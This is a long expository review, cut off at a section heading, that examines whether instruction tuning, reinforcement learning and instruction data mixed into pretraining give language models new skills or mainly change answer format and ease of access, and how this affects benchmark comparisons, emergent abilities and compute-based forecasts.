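Researchers gave the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 instructions it had seen during tuning that were wrong for the task but asked for the same form of answer. On seven BIG-bench datasets, the model scored higher on average with these than with correct instructions in new wording. The questions themselves may have made the task clear, so the instruction mainly indicated the form of the answer. Larger models were no less dependent on familiar wording than smaller ones, at least between 80 million and 11 billion parameters.

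### Tuned models and prompted base models

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested for new skills more directly. They tuned 90 models on 37 of the datasets used in FLAN, starting from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and from Mistral 7B. They compared the tuned models, prompted without examples, to base models prompted with solved examples.

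The scores of the prompted base models and their tuned versions were significantly correlated, so a tuned model usually did well on the same tasks as its prompted base model. The test also included BIG-bench tasks unlike those in the tuning data. The tuned models scored clearly above chance only on those tasks where the prompted base models did too.

Relative to guessing, a tuned model scored highest on datasets from its own tuning mixture, lower on related ones and lowest on unrelated ones. To check this pattern, the researchers tuned four versions of a model on mixtures that varied in their similarity to two inference tests. More similar mixtures gave higher scores, but with only two tests the trend was not statistically significant. Both base and tuned models also scored lower when the researchers replaced the familiar labels "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2".

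Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limits what a tuned model can do. The correlation between base and tuned models' scores isn't enough to establish this. Some tasks are harder than others for any model, so the scores would correlate even if tuning had added a skill that improved performance on every task. The absence of newly solved tasks is better evidence, but it comes from only a few tasks and light tuning.

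In *BOSE*, Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that unsuitable prompts can hide differences between base models. Among six Llama models, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B scored highest on several mathematics tests, but its base version scored poorly. The researchers replaced the usual prompts with worked examples and a minimal instruction, and cut off the output when a model started inventing another problem. They scored multiple-choice questions in the cloze format. With these changes, the base models' ranking moved closer to that of their tuned versions, as one would expect if the abilities were largely present before tuning.

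### What tuning adds to knowledge

A tuned model's reply can provide evidence of where its content came from. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) collected tuned models' replies to requests. At each point in a reply, they gave the base model the request and the reply so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the token the tuned model chose next. If that token ranked first, the base model would have made the same choice.

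Researchers compared full tuning, which adjusts all or most of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which trains a much smaller set of values that represents a restricted change to them. After LoRA tuning, the base model usually agreed with the tuned model's choice of next token, and most disagreements came in the first 5% of each sentence. They conclude that LoRA teaches a model how to start its answers and what style to use, and that pretraining supplies the rest.

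Full tuning changed the model's predictions throughout the reply, often for the worse. When a fully tuned model made a factual error, the wrong words had often appeared in tuning examples about similar subjects. LoRA with 1,000 examples got higher ratings for its replies to open-ended requests than full tuning with as many as 326,000.

Part of this result follows from the method, since LoRA leaves a model little capacity to learn new facts. The token comparison is also limited, because a base model may predict every later token of a good answer once given the first few words, yet never produce those first words unaided. Ghosh and colleagues restrict their conclusion to ordinary instruction data and say that other data may be needed to add knowledge.

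### One fact in six question formats

Access and format are hard to separate even for simple facts. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. The facts included capitals, official languages and the instruments musicians play. They asked about each fact in six formats and recorded when the model could reliably retrieve at least a quarter of the facts.

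| Question format | Training step |
|---|---|
| Complete a sentence | 70,000 |
| Fill in a blank | 70,000 |
| Answer an open question | 85,000 |
| Choose the right answer from four | 99,000 |
| Choose the wrong answer from two | 868,000 |
| Judge a statement true or false | End of the last pretraining stage |

Multiple-choice scores reached the threshold only somewhat later than completion scores, but scores in the last two formats reached it much later. Part of the delay may be due to the threshold itself, which is an average score of 0.6 after correcting for guessing. This corresponds to a raw probability of 0.6 for completion, 0.7 for questions with four options and 0.8 for true or false. Scores in all six formats passed the threshold before instruction tuning began. Practice with multiple choice during pretraining may account for part of newer models' lead.

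If the model stored each fact in one place, it should be able to retrieve a known fact in any format it had learned. It could not do so for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that the researchers could test. The model retrieved facts in other formats much more often when it could already write the answer than when it could only pick it from a list.

After tuning, few formats were much harder than others overall, but which facts the model got right still depended on how the question was asked. Differences between formats explained 60% of the variation in the model's scores at the end of the main pretraining stage, 12% at the end of pretraining and 1% after supervised tuning. But the share due to particular combinations of fact and format rose from 10% to 23% in the final model. The comparison is slightly uneven because the tests after tuning left out sentence completion.

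Elhelo and colleagues also looked inside other models for components that could explain this. In OLMo 2 7B, they switched off small groups of components chosen for one fact in one format. For facts about official languages, accuracy in that format fell by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same facts in other formats changed by no more than 8%. A similar test on Gemma 2 9B showed smaller losses when the model could reason in writing before it answered. Written reasoning may therefore give the model another route to a fact, which would make it a form of easier access.

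### Literary and linguistic analysis

The gap between base and tuned models is much larger on open-ended analysis. For *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), Foster, McGillivray and colleagues collected 236 questions from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars, each with an ideal answer. One question is what a speaker means by replying "Drop the lore man" to someone who has a long backstory to tell. A full answer must explain that the reply could be a request to hear the story or to leave it out.

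Human assessors gave the base version of a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model 2.5% of the available marks and its instruction-tuned version 34.9%. For DeepSeek V3, the scores were 2.7% and 40.5%. Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training adds linguistic skills one at a time, without a general ability to analyze language.

The experiment can't establish that tuning added the skills. The base models received no worked examples, so nothing in the prompt indicated that an explanation was expected. They also had shorter output limits, and the Mistral base model left 22 questions blank. The marking scheme required answers to explain the relevant concept, but the base models' replies rarely contained the requested analysis. A model that recognized both meanings of "drop" but continued the dialogue instead of explaining them would get no marks. Foster and colleagues cite earlier research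 in which models recognized grammatical distinctions more reliably than they answered explicit questions about them. Giving the base models a few worked analyses in the prompt would better test how much skill they lacked.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Researchers have a similar dispute about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards enables a model to solve problems that its base version could not. In this method, a program checks the model's answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The method clearly raises scores on mathematics and programming.

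Much of the evidence uses pass@*k*, the general form of the pass@20 score in the GSM8K comparison. If each of *k* attempts at a problem independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, while a high *k* gives credit for rare successes.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

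| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6% | 36% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is far more reliable, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it has enough attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. Trained models led at small *k*, but their base versions overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at *k* = 128. The base models had no solved examples in their prompts. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

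A final answer can be right even if the reasoning is wrong, so Yue and colleagues read the replies to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. They also saw the reversal in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test. The trained model's less varied output explains only part of the reversal, because raising its temperature to restore variety did not close the gap.

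Distillation, a form of supervised tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 outscored its base version at every number of attempts tested, which is better evidence of a new skill.

Later studies accept that pass@*k* often falls but dispute what this means. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that the model usually makes only eight attempts at each problem during training. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256 but keeps narrowing the range of solutions the model produces. In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass over the data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks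 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also found that, early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The new solutions may still have been within the base model's reach, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Their other experiment is more convincing. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. A drop in pass@256 under the standard method is therefore not a general limit of reinforcement learning.

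*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how a model could solve new problems by using its existing skills better. If a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes all 50 about once in 70,000 attempts, and even pass@256 is only about 0.4%. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model solves the problem on 36% of attempts. For any practical purpose this is a new ability, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

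Standard training still has difficulty with such problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that when every attempt at a problem fails, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce, and argues that training then needs some outside structure. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. Training may settle on a wrong approach to such a problem before finding a correct one.

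Other evidence for new abilities is weaker. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their starting versions as *k* increased. However, its tests stopped at 16 attempts, and the reversals Yue and colleagues found often appeared only with more. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the dispute as unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behavior near the edge of the base model's competence. That seems the best reading of these experiments, which mostly use small open models. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result.

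### Which explanation fits which task

For classification with a fixed list of answers, learning the answer format explains much of the gain, especially in small or older models. The clearest example is the first 30 points of Kung and Peng's T5 result. Easier access better explains the gains on translation and factual questions, because FLAN's base model nearly matched FLAN on these when given a few examples. Neither may help on tasks that resemble ordinary text, and T0 even did better on HellaSwag without instructions.

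Tuning plausibly teaches new skills on tasks close to the tuning data, and distillation plausibly does so in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on long problems mainly makes existing skills more reliable, although enough added reliability can let a model solve new problems. For literary analysis, the comparison between base and tuned models is too uneven to show whether tuning adds ability, makes existing ability easier to access or teaches an answer format.

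How to interpret a base model's low score depends on why tuning raises it. For example, a base model might score 30% and its tuned version 70%. If the gap comes from answer format, the 30% underestimates the base model's ability, and a better prompt can recover much of the difference without tuning. If tuning made an existing skill easier to call on, 70% is what an ordinary user gets, but a skilled user could already have come close with the base model. The 40-point gap measures a difference in what the two models can do only if tuning taught a new skill. This matters particularly for safety tests, because a low score with a poor prompt doesn't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

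The value of a rare success also depends on whether someone can recognize it. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a model 256 times and keep the one program that works, so pass@256 is close to the relevant measure. A patient who asks a medical question has no such test and needs the first answer to be right.

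## Instruction data inside pretraining and sudden jumps with scale

Since about 2023, developers have often mixed instructions and question-answer pairs into pretraining. The comparisons so far treat base models as having had no practice with instructions or test questions, which is often untrue of models released since then. A model released as "base" may already be partly tuned, and its lead over an older base model may come from practice with the test format. Such practice also affects claims that some abilities appear suddenly once models reach a certain size.

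### How instruction data entered pretraining

Instructions and answers are text, so developers can add them to the pretraining data and the model will learn to predict them like any other page. The result still counts as a base model because no separate tuning stage follows. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that developers' technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo added instruction data, and the StableLM 2 developers rewrote some datasets to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing which mixtures gave better benchmark scores. Choosing data this way can favor text that resembles the tests, even if nobody adds instructions on purpose.

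Instruction data can make up a small percentage of a pretraining collection and still amount to many tokens. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes an encoder, a model that reads a whole text and fills in hidden words. Instruction data made up 2.5% of its 2 trillion training tokens, or about 50 billion tokens, 200 times as many as were used to tune FLAN. The model recognized the multiple-choice format without any tuning.

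Developers often add instruction data in "mid-training", a stage after the main part of pretraining and before post-training. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), a model needs much less tuning later if about 1% of its training samples are instructions.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) measures how instruction data in pretraining affects benchmark scores. The researchers continued pretraining from the same partly trained model in two separate runs of 50,000 steps each. The runs were identical except that one used only natural text and the other added 7% instruction data. The instruction data raised the MMLU score by about 7 points, with comparable gains on ARC, GSM8K and a programming test. The researchers point out that this is enough to reorder public leaderboards, and they released versions of their model with and without the instruction data.

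### Leaked questions and practice on the task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call these practices training on the test task. They distinguish this from leakage, also called contamination, in which the test questions end up in the training data. Leakage may let a model repeat memorized answers, but it doesn't help with new questions. Training on thousands of other multiple-choice questions will also improve the model's performance on questions written after its training ended. Replacing or hiding the test questions therefore protects against leakage but not against training on the test task.

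Researchers agree that leakage is wrong. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to high-altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage and which the organizers did not ban. Benchmark scores are hard to compare because some models have had much more practice than others, and developers rarely publish enough about their data to show how much.

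Practice and leakage can occur together in real data. The *Index SLM Technical Report* cites an earlier finding that some developers appear to have included GSM8K's training questions in pretraining, which is practice, or even its test questions, which is leakage.

### Comparing 56 base models at equal compute

To measure how much practice matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They included a model only if a public leaderboard listed it as pretrained, its technical report mentioned no tuning, and its number of training tokens was known. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because reports of instruction data in pretraining began around then. They gave every model five solved examples on MMLU and GSM8K.

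Newer models might score higher simply because developers used more computation. The researchers controlled for this by fitting the equation

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r* + ε,

where

- *A* is the model's accuracy;
- *C* is its pretraining compute;
- *r* is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU;
- *c*ₑ is the logarithm of the compute at which scores begin to rise above guessing;
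- α is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log compute;
- *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one;
- θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute;
- ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

The "max" keeps the compute term at zero for models below the threshold. Suppose scores on a four-option test begin to rise at 10²² operations and gain 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute. An older model trained with 10²³ operations should then score 40%. If θ is 7 points, a newer model with the same compute should score 47%, and an older model would need about three times as much compute to match it.

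The fitted lead, θ, was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, and the equation explained at least 90% of the variation in scores on each test. The lead was statistically significant even though the researchers grouped models by family, which they did because models from the same developer are not independent evidence. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 gave leads of 6 to 7 points on MMLU and 15 to 16 on GSM8K.

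They then tuned all 56 models on the same data and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Each model went through the data three times, which took little computation compared with pretraining. Older models gained much more than newer ones, often rising from chance by ten points or more. The remaining gap between older and newer models was about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

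Tuning settings that happened to suit older models could have produced this result. To check, the researchers gave newer models whichever of five learning rates produced the best MMLU score and kept the original settings for older models. The estimated difference moved only from half a point in favor of older models to half a point in favor of newer ones.

### Recreating the gap

If practice explains the lead of newer models, giving older models practice should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this using only models from before November 2023. They tuned copies of the larger models for one pass through the same data and compared them with the originals. The tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When they then tuned both groups further, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

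They also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and accuracy. With GSM8K scores, it was right 73.9% of the time. When they replaced the older models with tuned copies, it was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

A second experiment changed the test instead of the models. On ARC and HellaSwag, which the leaderboard scored in the cloze format, newer models had no significant lead. The researchers rewrote these questions with the four options under letters, as in MMLU, and scored MMLU in the cloze format. The table shows the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

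| Test | Cloze format | With letters | With letters, after the same tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC, challenge set | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions and correct answers are the same in each format, so better knowledge or memorized answers can't easily explain the large gaps between newer and older models in the lettered format. Newer models were mainly better at using that format. For all three tests, the models were tuned on the same collection of multiple-choice questions, so practice with the format helped even when the subject matter differed.

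There is no similar check for GSM8K, where models write out their answers. The 600,000 problems used for tuning could have taught older models real arithmetic skills. If so, the newer models' 19-point lead before tuning was a real difference in ability. The results show that the difference took little training to remove, but not that it was only familiarity with the test.

The adjustment worked less well on some newer benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, tuning reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, perhaps partly because most of the tuning questions had four options. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each question, tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining lead was no longer significant. On the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark, the lead hardly changed, going from 1.6 to 1.3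 points.

GPQA and MuSR are useful for studying leakage because the makers of a public leaderboard chose them as tests unlikely to have leaked. Access to GPQA's questions is restricted, and MuSR was new. Newer models still led older ones by about 1.5 points on each test, and tuning removed almost all of this lead.

### Assumptions behind a causal reading

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models score higher mainly because they have trained more on the test task. They could not observe this cause directly, since nobody outside the companies knows how much each model trained on the task. They assume that a model's date influences its compute, its amount of training on the test task and any other features that affect accuracy. Tuning all the models is meant to equalize their training on the task, so that any remaining lead must have another cause.

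The comparison between older and newer models is fair only if training on task-like data stops helping after a certain amount. Otherwise, a newer model that had trained on such data before the experiment would still have had more of this training in total after it. Older models did catch up, which is some evidence that the tuning was sufficient. The comparison also depends on tuning a finished model having much the same effect as mixing similar data into pretraining. The classifier could not separate tuned older models from newer ones, which supports this assumption, though only for the two features it used. The estimates also rely on simple mathematical relationships between date, compute, training on task-like data and accuracy.

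Under these assumptions, practice accounts for 7.1 points of newer models' lead on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, and the estimated contribution of everything else is close to zero. That estimate has a standard error of 0.9 points on MMLU but 3.2 on GSM8K, so other improvements could still contribute several points on GSM8K.

The date is also only a rough proxy for training practice. When the researchers divided the models by language, those trained on both English and Chinese outscored the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and tuning again removed the gap. They consider this a successful check of their method. It also shows that splitting the models at November 2023 is not the only way to produce this pattern, and the common factor may be which developers added task data.

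If the conclusion is right, untuned scores greatly exaggerate recent progress per unit of compute. The researchers measured progress as the area between the best scores at each level of compute before November 2023 and the best scores across all the models. Tuning shrank this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. It also removed Qwen 1.5's apparent advantage over Llama 2 and Pythia, an older family whose models had all scored near chance.

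Newer models still have a practical advantage. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which used a similar amount of pretraining compute, but it takes much less compute to run because it is smaller. The study's models all date from mid-2024 or earlier and took fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train, so it can't show how much practice contributes to the lead of current models.

### Ranking models after equal preparation

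Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same adjustment to more benchmarks. They used 61 base and instruction-tuned models from six families. For each of 24 benchmarks, they tuned a separate copy of every model on that benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 tuned models. The benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, science, medicine and mathematics, and most were multiple choice.

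The researchers wanted to know whether different benchmarks would rank the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A value of 1 means that two benchmarks give identical rankings, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The average over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 without tuning or solved examples and 0.76 after tuning, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. On average, two benchmarks ordered roughly 24% of model pairs differently before tuning and 12% after it. Giving the untuned models five solved examples raised average agreement to 0.61, so a few-shot prompt provided part of the benefit.

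The largest change was on NQ-Open, a test of factual questions with written answers. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. After tuning, a single number per model, which increased with pretraining compute, accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Benchmarks that seem to measure separate abilities may therefore partly measure differences in how models were prepared.

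However, much of the agreement arises because large models generally outscore small ones. The next table shows average agreement among models of similar size.

| Parameters | Without tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
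| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Someone choosing a model usually has a size in mind, because size determines the cost of running it. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still ranked 36% of model pairs differently after tuning. Equal preparation improved agreement in every size group, but for models of similar size, the ranking on one benchmark is still a weak guide to the ranking on another.

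The choice of models and benchmarks limits the result further. No model had more than 14 billion parameters. The researchers started with 37 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack. They dropped seven that require written answers, mostly because of the cost. They also dropped five on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with tuning, and one whose ranking ran opposite to almost all the others. Each exclusion had a reason, but leaving out benchmarks that behave oddly tends to raise average agreement.

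Zhang and colleagues say they measure a model's potential, meaning how well it can perform after being tuned for a particular task. This is useful to a company that plans to tune a model for its own purposes. Someone using a chatbot as released cares about its performance without that tuning, and models can rank differently on the two measures. The method also requires access that some commercial providers don't offer. The researchers recommend using it alongside ordinary testing.

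### Abilities that appear suddenly

Differences in preparation also affect how scores change as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities are absent in small models and present in large ones, and called these abilities emergent. Scores for an emergent ability stay near chance over a wide range of compute and then rise quickly. Extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the rise.

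"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that appear only in larger models, most of them tested with a few solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 models could do almost no three-digit addition and subtraction until about 2 × 10²² training operations, or 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ clearly did. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 failed. Google's PaLM succeeded at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

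Wei and colleagues also counted the benefit of instruction tuning as emergent, since in FLAN it helped only large models, though they noted that T0 succeeded at smaller sizes. If such jumps are common, developers and governments can't rely on tests of current models to predict what the next ones will do, including anything dangerous.

One objection is that the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that right-or-wrong scores can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose a model must write five digits and gets a point only if all are correct. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% and then to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 17% and then to 59%. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six emergent BIG-bench tasks, the probability of the right answer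 improved at model sizes where the score stayed flat.

This objection explains jumps on long answers better than jumps on multiple choice, where the model produces only one letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which gives credit for partial improvement because it measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Performance still jumped on MMLU, and it also jumped on lettered versions of ARC and HellaSwag at around 10²² to 10²³ operations. In the cloze format, performance on ARC and HellaSwag improved without a jump. A likely reason is that small models can't use the lettered format, so no scoring rule applied to the letter probabilities can measure their knowledge.

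### The argument from in-context learning

Another explanation is that the jumps reflect a single general ability to learn from examples in the prompt, known as in-context learning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes the main evidence, a 2023 study by Lu and colleagues. Lu's group tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. One of the two relied on memory of Hindu mythology, and the other on grammar. The group concluded that apparent emergent abilities are mostly in-context learning, and that instruction tuning improves scores without creating real reasoning.

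This argument fits the few-shot results for base models if larger models use the examples better. However, it doesn't explain why the ability to use examples improves suddenly on some tasks. A low score without examples may also reflect an unclear prompt. Berti and colleagues add that much stronger models have appeared since, such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Such models also had extensive post-training, so their scores don't measure the effect of scale alone.

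### Jumps that move as models train on the task

If small models fail because they are unprepared, preparing them should make the jump occur at a smaller scale. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on the models from before November 2023 by measuring their scores at several points during tuning. For each point, they estimated the compute at which scores rise above chance. They also measured how well a straight line fits accuracy against log compute, using *R*², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

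| Tuning examples | Compute at which MMLU scores leave chance | Fit of a straight line (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The threshold fell by a factor of 23, roughly from the scale of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to that of a 410-million-parameter one. On GSM8K it fell by a factor of 17 after 320,000 examples, though the straight line fitted less well (*R*² = 0.86). The fitted equation still places the very smallest models at chance, so the jump remains but occurs at a smaller scale. Over most of the range tested, scores now rise steadily enough that small models give useful information about larger ones.

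This explanation fits MMLU well, where a small model can learn to use the lettered format through practice. It is again less certain for GSM8K, because the model may have learned new mathematics from the worked solutions.

### Predicting a jump by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used the same effect to forecast where a jump will occur. They wanted to predict the few-shot performance of larger models using only models that still scored near chance. They measured a model's progress by its pretraining loss instead of its compute, because models of different sizes with the same loss performed similarly. Their equation for the score is

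score = *s* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *b*,

where *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *b* is the score near chance, *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and *s* is how steeply it rises. A lower loss means a better model, so the score stays at *b* until *L* falls below *E*.

Tuning a model on more examples of the task raises *E*, which means that weaker models succeed. Snell and colleagues describe this with

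*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)ᵃ + *c*,

where *D* is the number of tuning examples and *k*, *a* and *c* are numbers that they fit to the data. They tune small models on samples of different sizes, fit the curve and follow it down to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt. Suppose *k* is 0.1, *a* is 1, *c* is 1.8 and logarithms are to base 10. Scores then start to rise at a loss of 2.2 with 10,000 tuning examples and 2.1 with 1,000. With five examples the curve gives 1.87, so an untuned model should start to succeed with a five-example prompt once its loss falls below 1.87.

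They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open model family with published intermediate versions. They fitted the curve to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored near chance with few-shot prompts, and checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The four tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. All four predictions came within 0.1 of the loss at which the jump occurred.

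To see how far ahead they could predict, they left out the more advanced versions of the small model. On MMLU, the method still worked when the earliest successful model had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The equivalent figure was 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about two times on CommonsenseQA and CoLA. These figures are not sharp limits, since one GSM8K prediction within the range narrowly missed.

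The researchers then applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems on its first attempt. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check this with. The predicted improvement in loss was only about 0.15, so an error of 0.1, which they count as a successful prediction, could mean a large error in model size.

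The method also depends on the pretraining data. A second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, started to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, as Snell and colleagues had predicted from its smallest models. They caution that their curves may not transfer to other architectures or training methods. Tuning on a single task may also be less informative about systems that must combine many skills, such as agents.

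### Where the accounts agree and which jumps remain

All of these accounts imply that the scale at which performance jumps depends on more than the ability being measured. Wei and colleagues noted that better data could lower that scale, and solved examples, the answer format and tuning can also change it.

The accounts differ on what preparation does. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues see it as removing a source of distortion from comparisons between models. Lu's group regards success that depends on examples as evidence against a separate reasoning ability. Snell and colleagues leave open whether tuning brings out abilities a model already has or helps it acquire them faster.

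Some jumps fit none of these explanations well. Berti and colleagues list modular arithmetic, answering questions about the periodic table, translating French to English and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Performance on these tasks rose sharply even when scoring gave partial credit, and most of the tasks had solved examples in the prompt. The tuning experiments covered none of them, so it is unknown whether tuning would make the rises more gradual.

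Chance differences between training runs may explain other sudden jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study that trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes, changing only the random starting point. Near the scale of a jump, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but a developer who trained one model at each size would see a sudden jump if the larger one happened to succeed. This would explain why a jump looks sharp, though not why a single run either learns the task or fails.

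Some tasks may require a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task that a model can solve only if it has enough layers, the steps that process a text in sequence. More lenient scoring or more training can't make up for too few layers. The result shows that such a requirement can cause a sudden jump, but it doesn't establish that any of the jumps on standard benchmarks have this cause.

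## Forecasting scores from training compute

Many forecasts of AI progress assume that benchmark scores rise steadily with training compute. A sudden jump in scores breaks this assumption. But a forecast can also fail when scores rise smoothly, because it usually draws on models with different amounts of tuning.

### From past models to a forecast

A forecaster starts by collecting models that have taken the same test and estimating the pretraining compute of each, usually as six times its parameters times its training tokens. Llama 2 7B trained on 2 trillion tokens, for example, which gives 8.4 × 10²² operations. Compute varies between models by factors of thousands, so the forecaster works with its logarithm and fits a line,

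score = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*,

where *C* is the compute and *b* is the number of points that scores gain with each tenfold increase. Extending the line to the compute of a planned model gives its predicted score.

Forecasters often fit scores with an S-shaped curve because a straight line eventually passes 100%. The curve is σ(*a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*), where *C* is training compute and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and it flattens out near 0% and 100%. The straight line is enough to show how tuning affects a forecast.

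Instruction tuning complicates forecasts from training compute because it can raise a score by many points while adding very little compute. On a plot of scores against compute, the gain therefore looks like a result of pretraining.

### One tuned model among three

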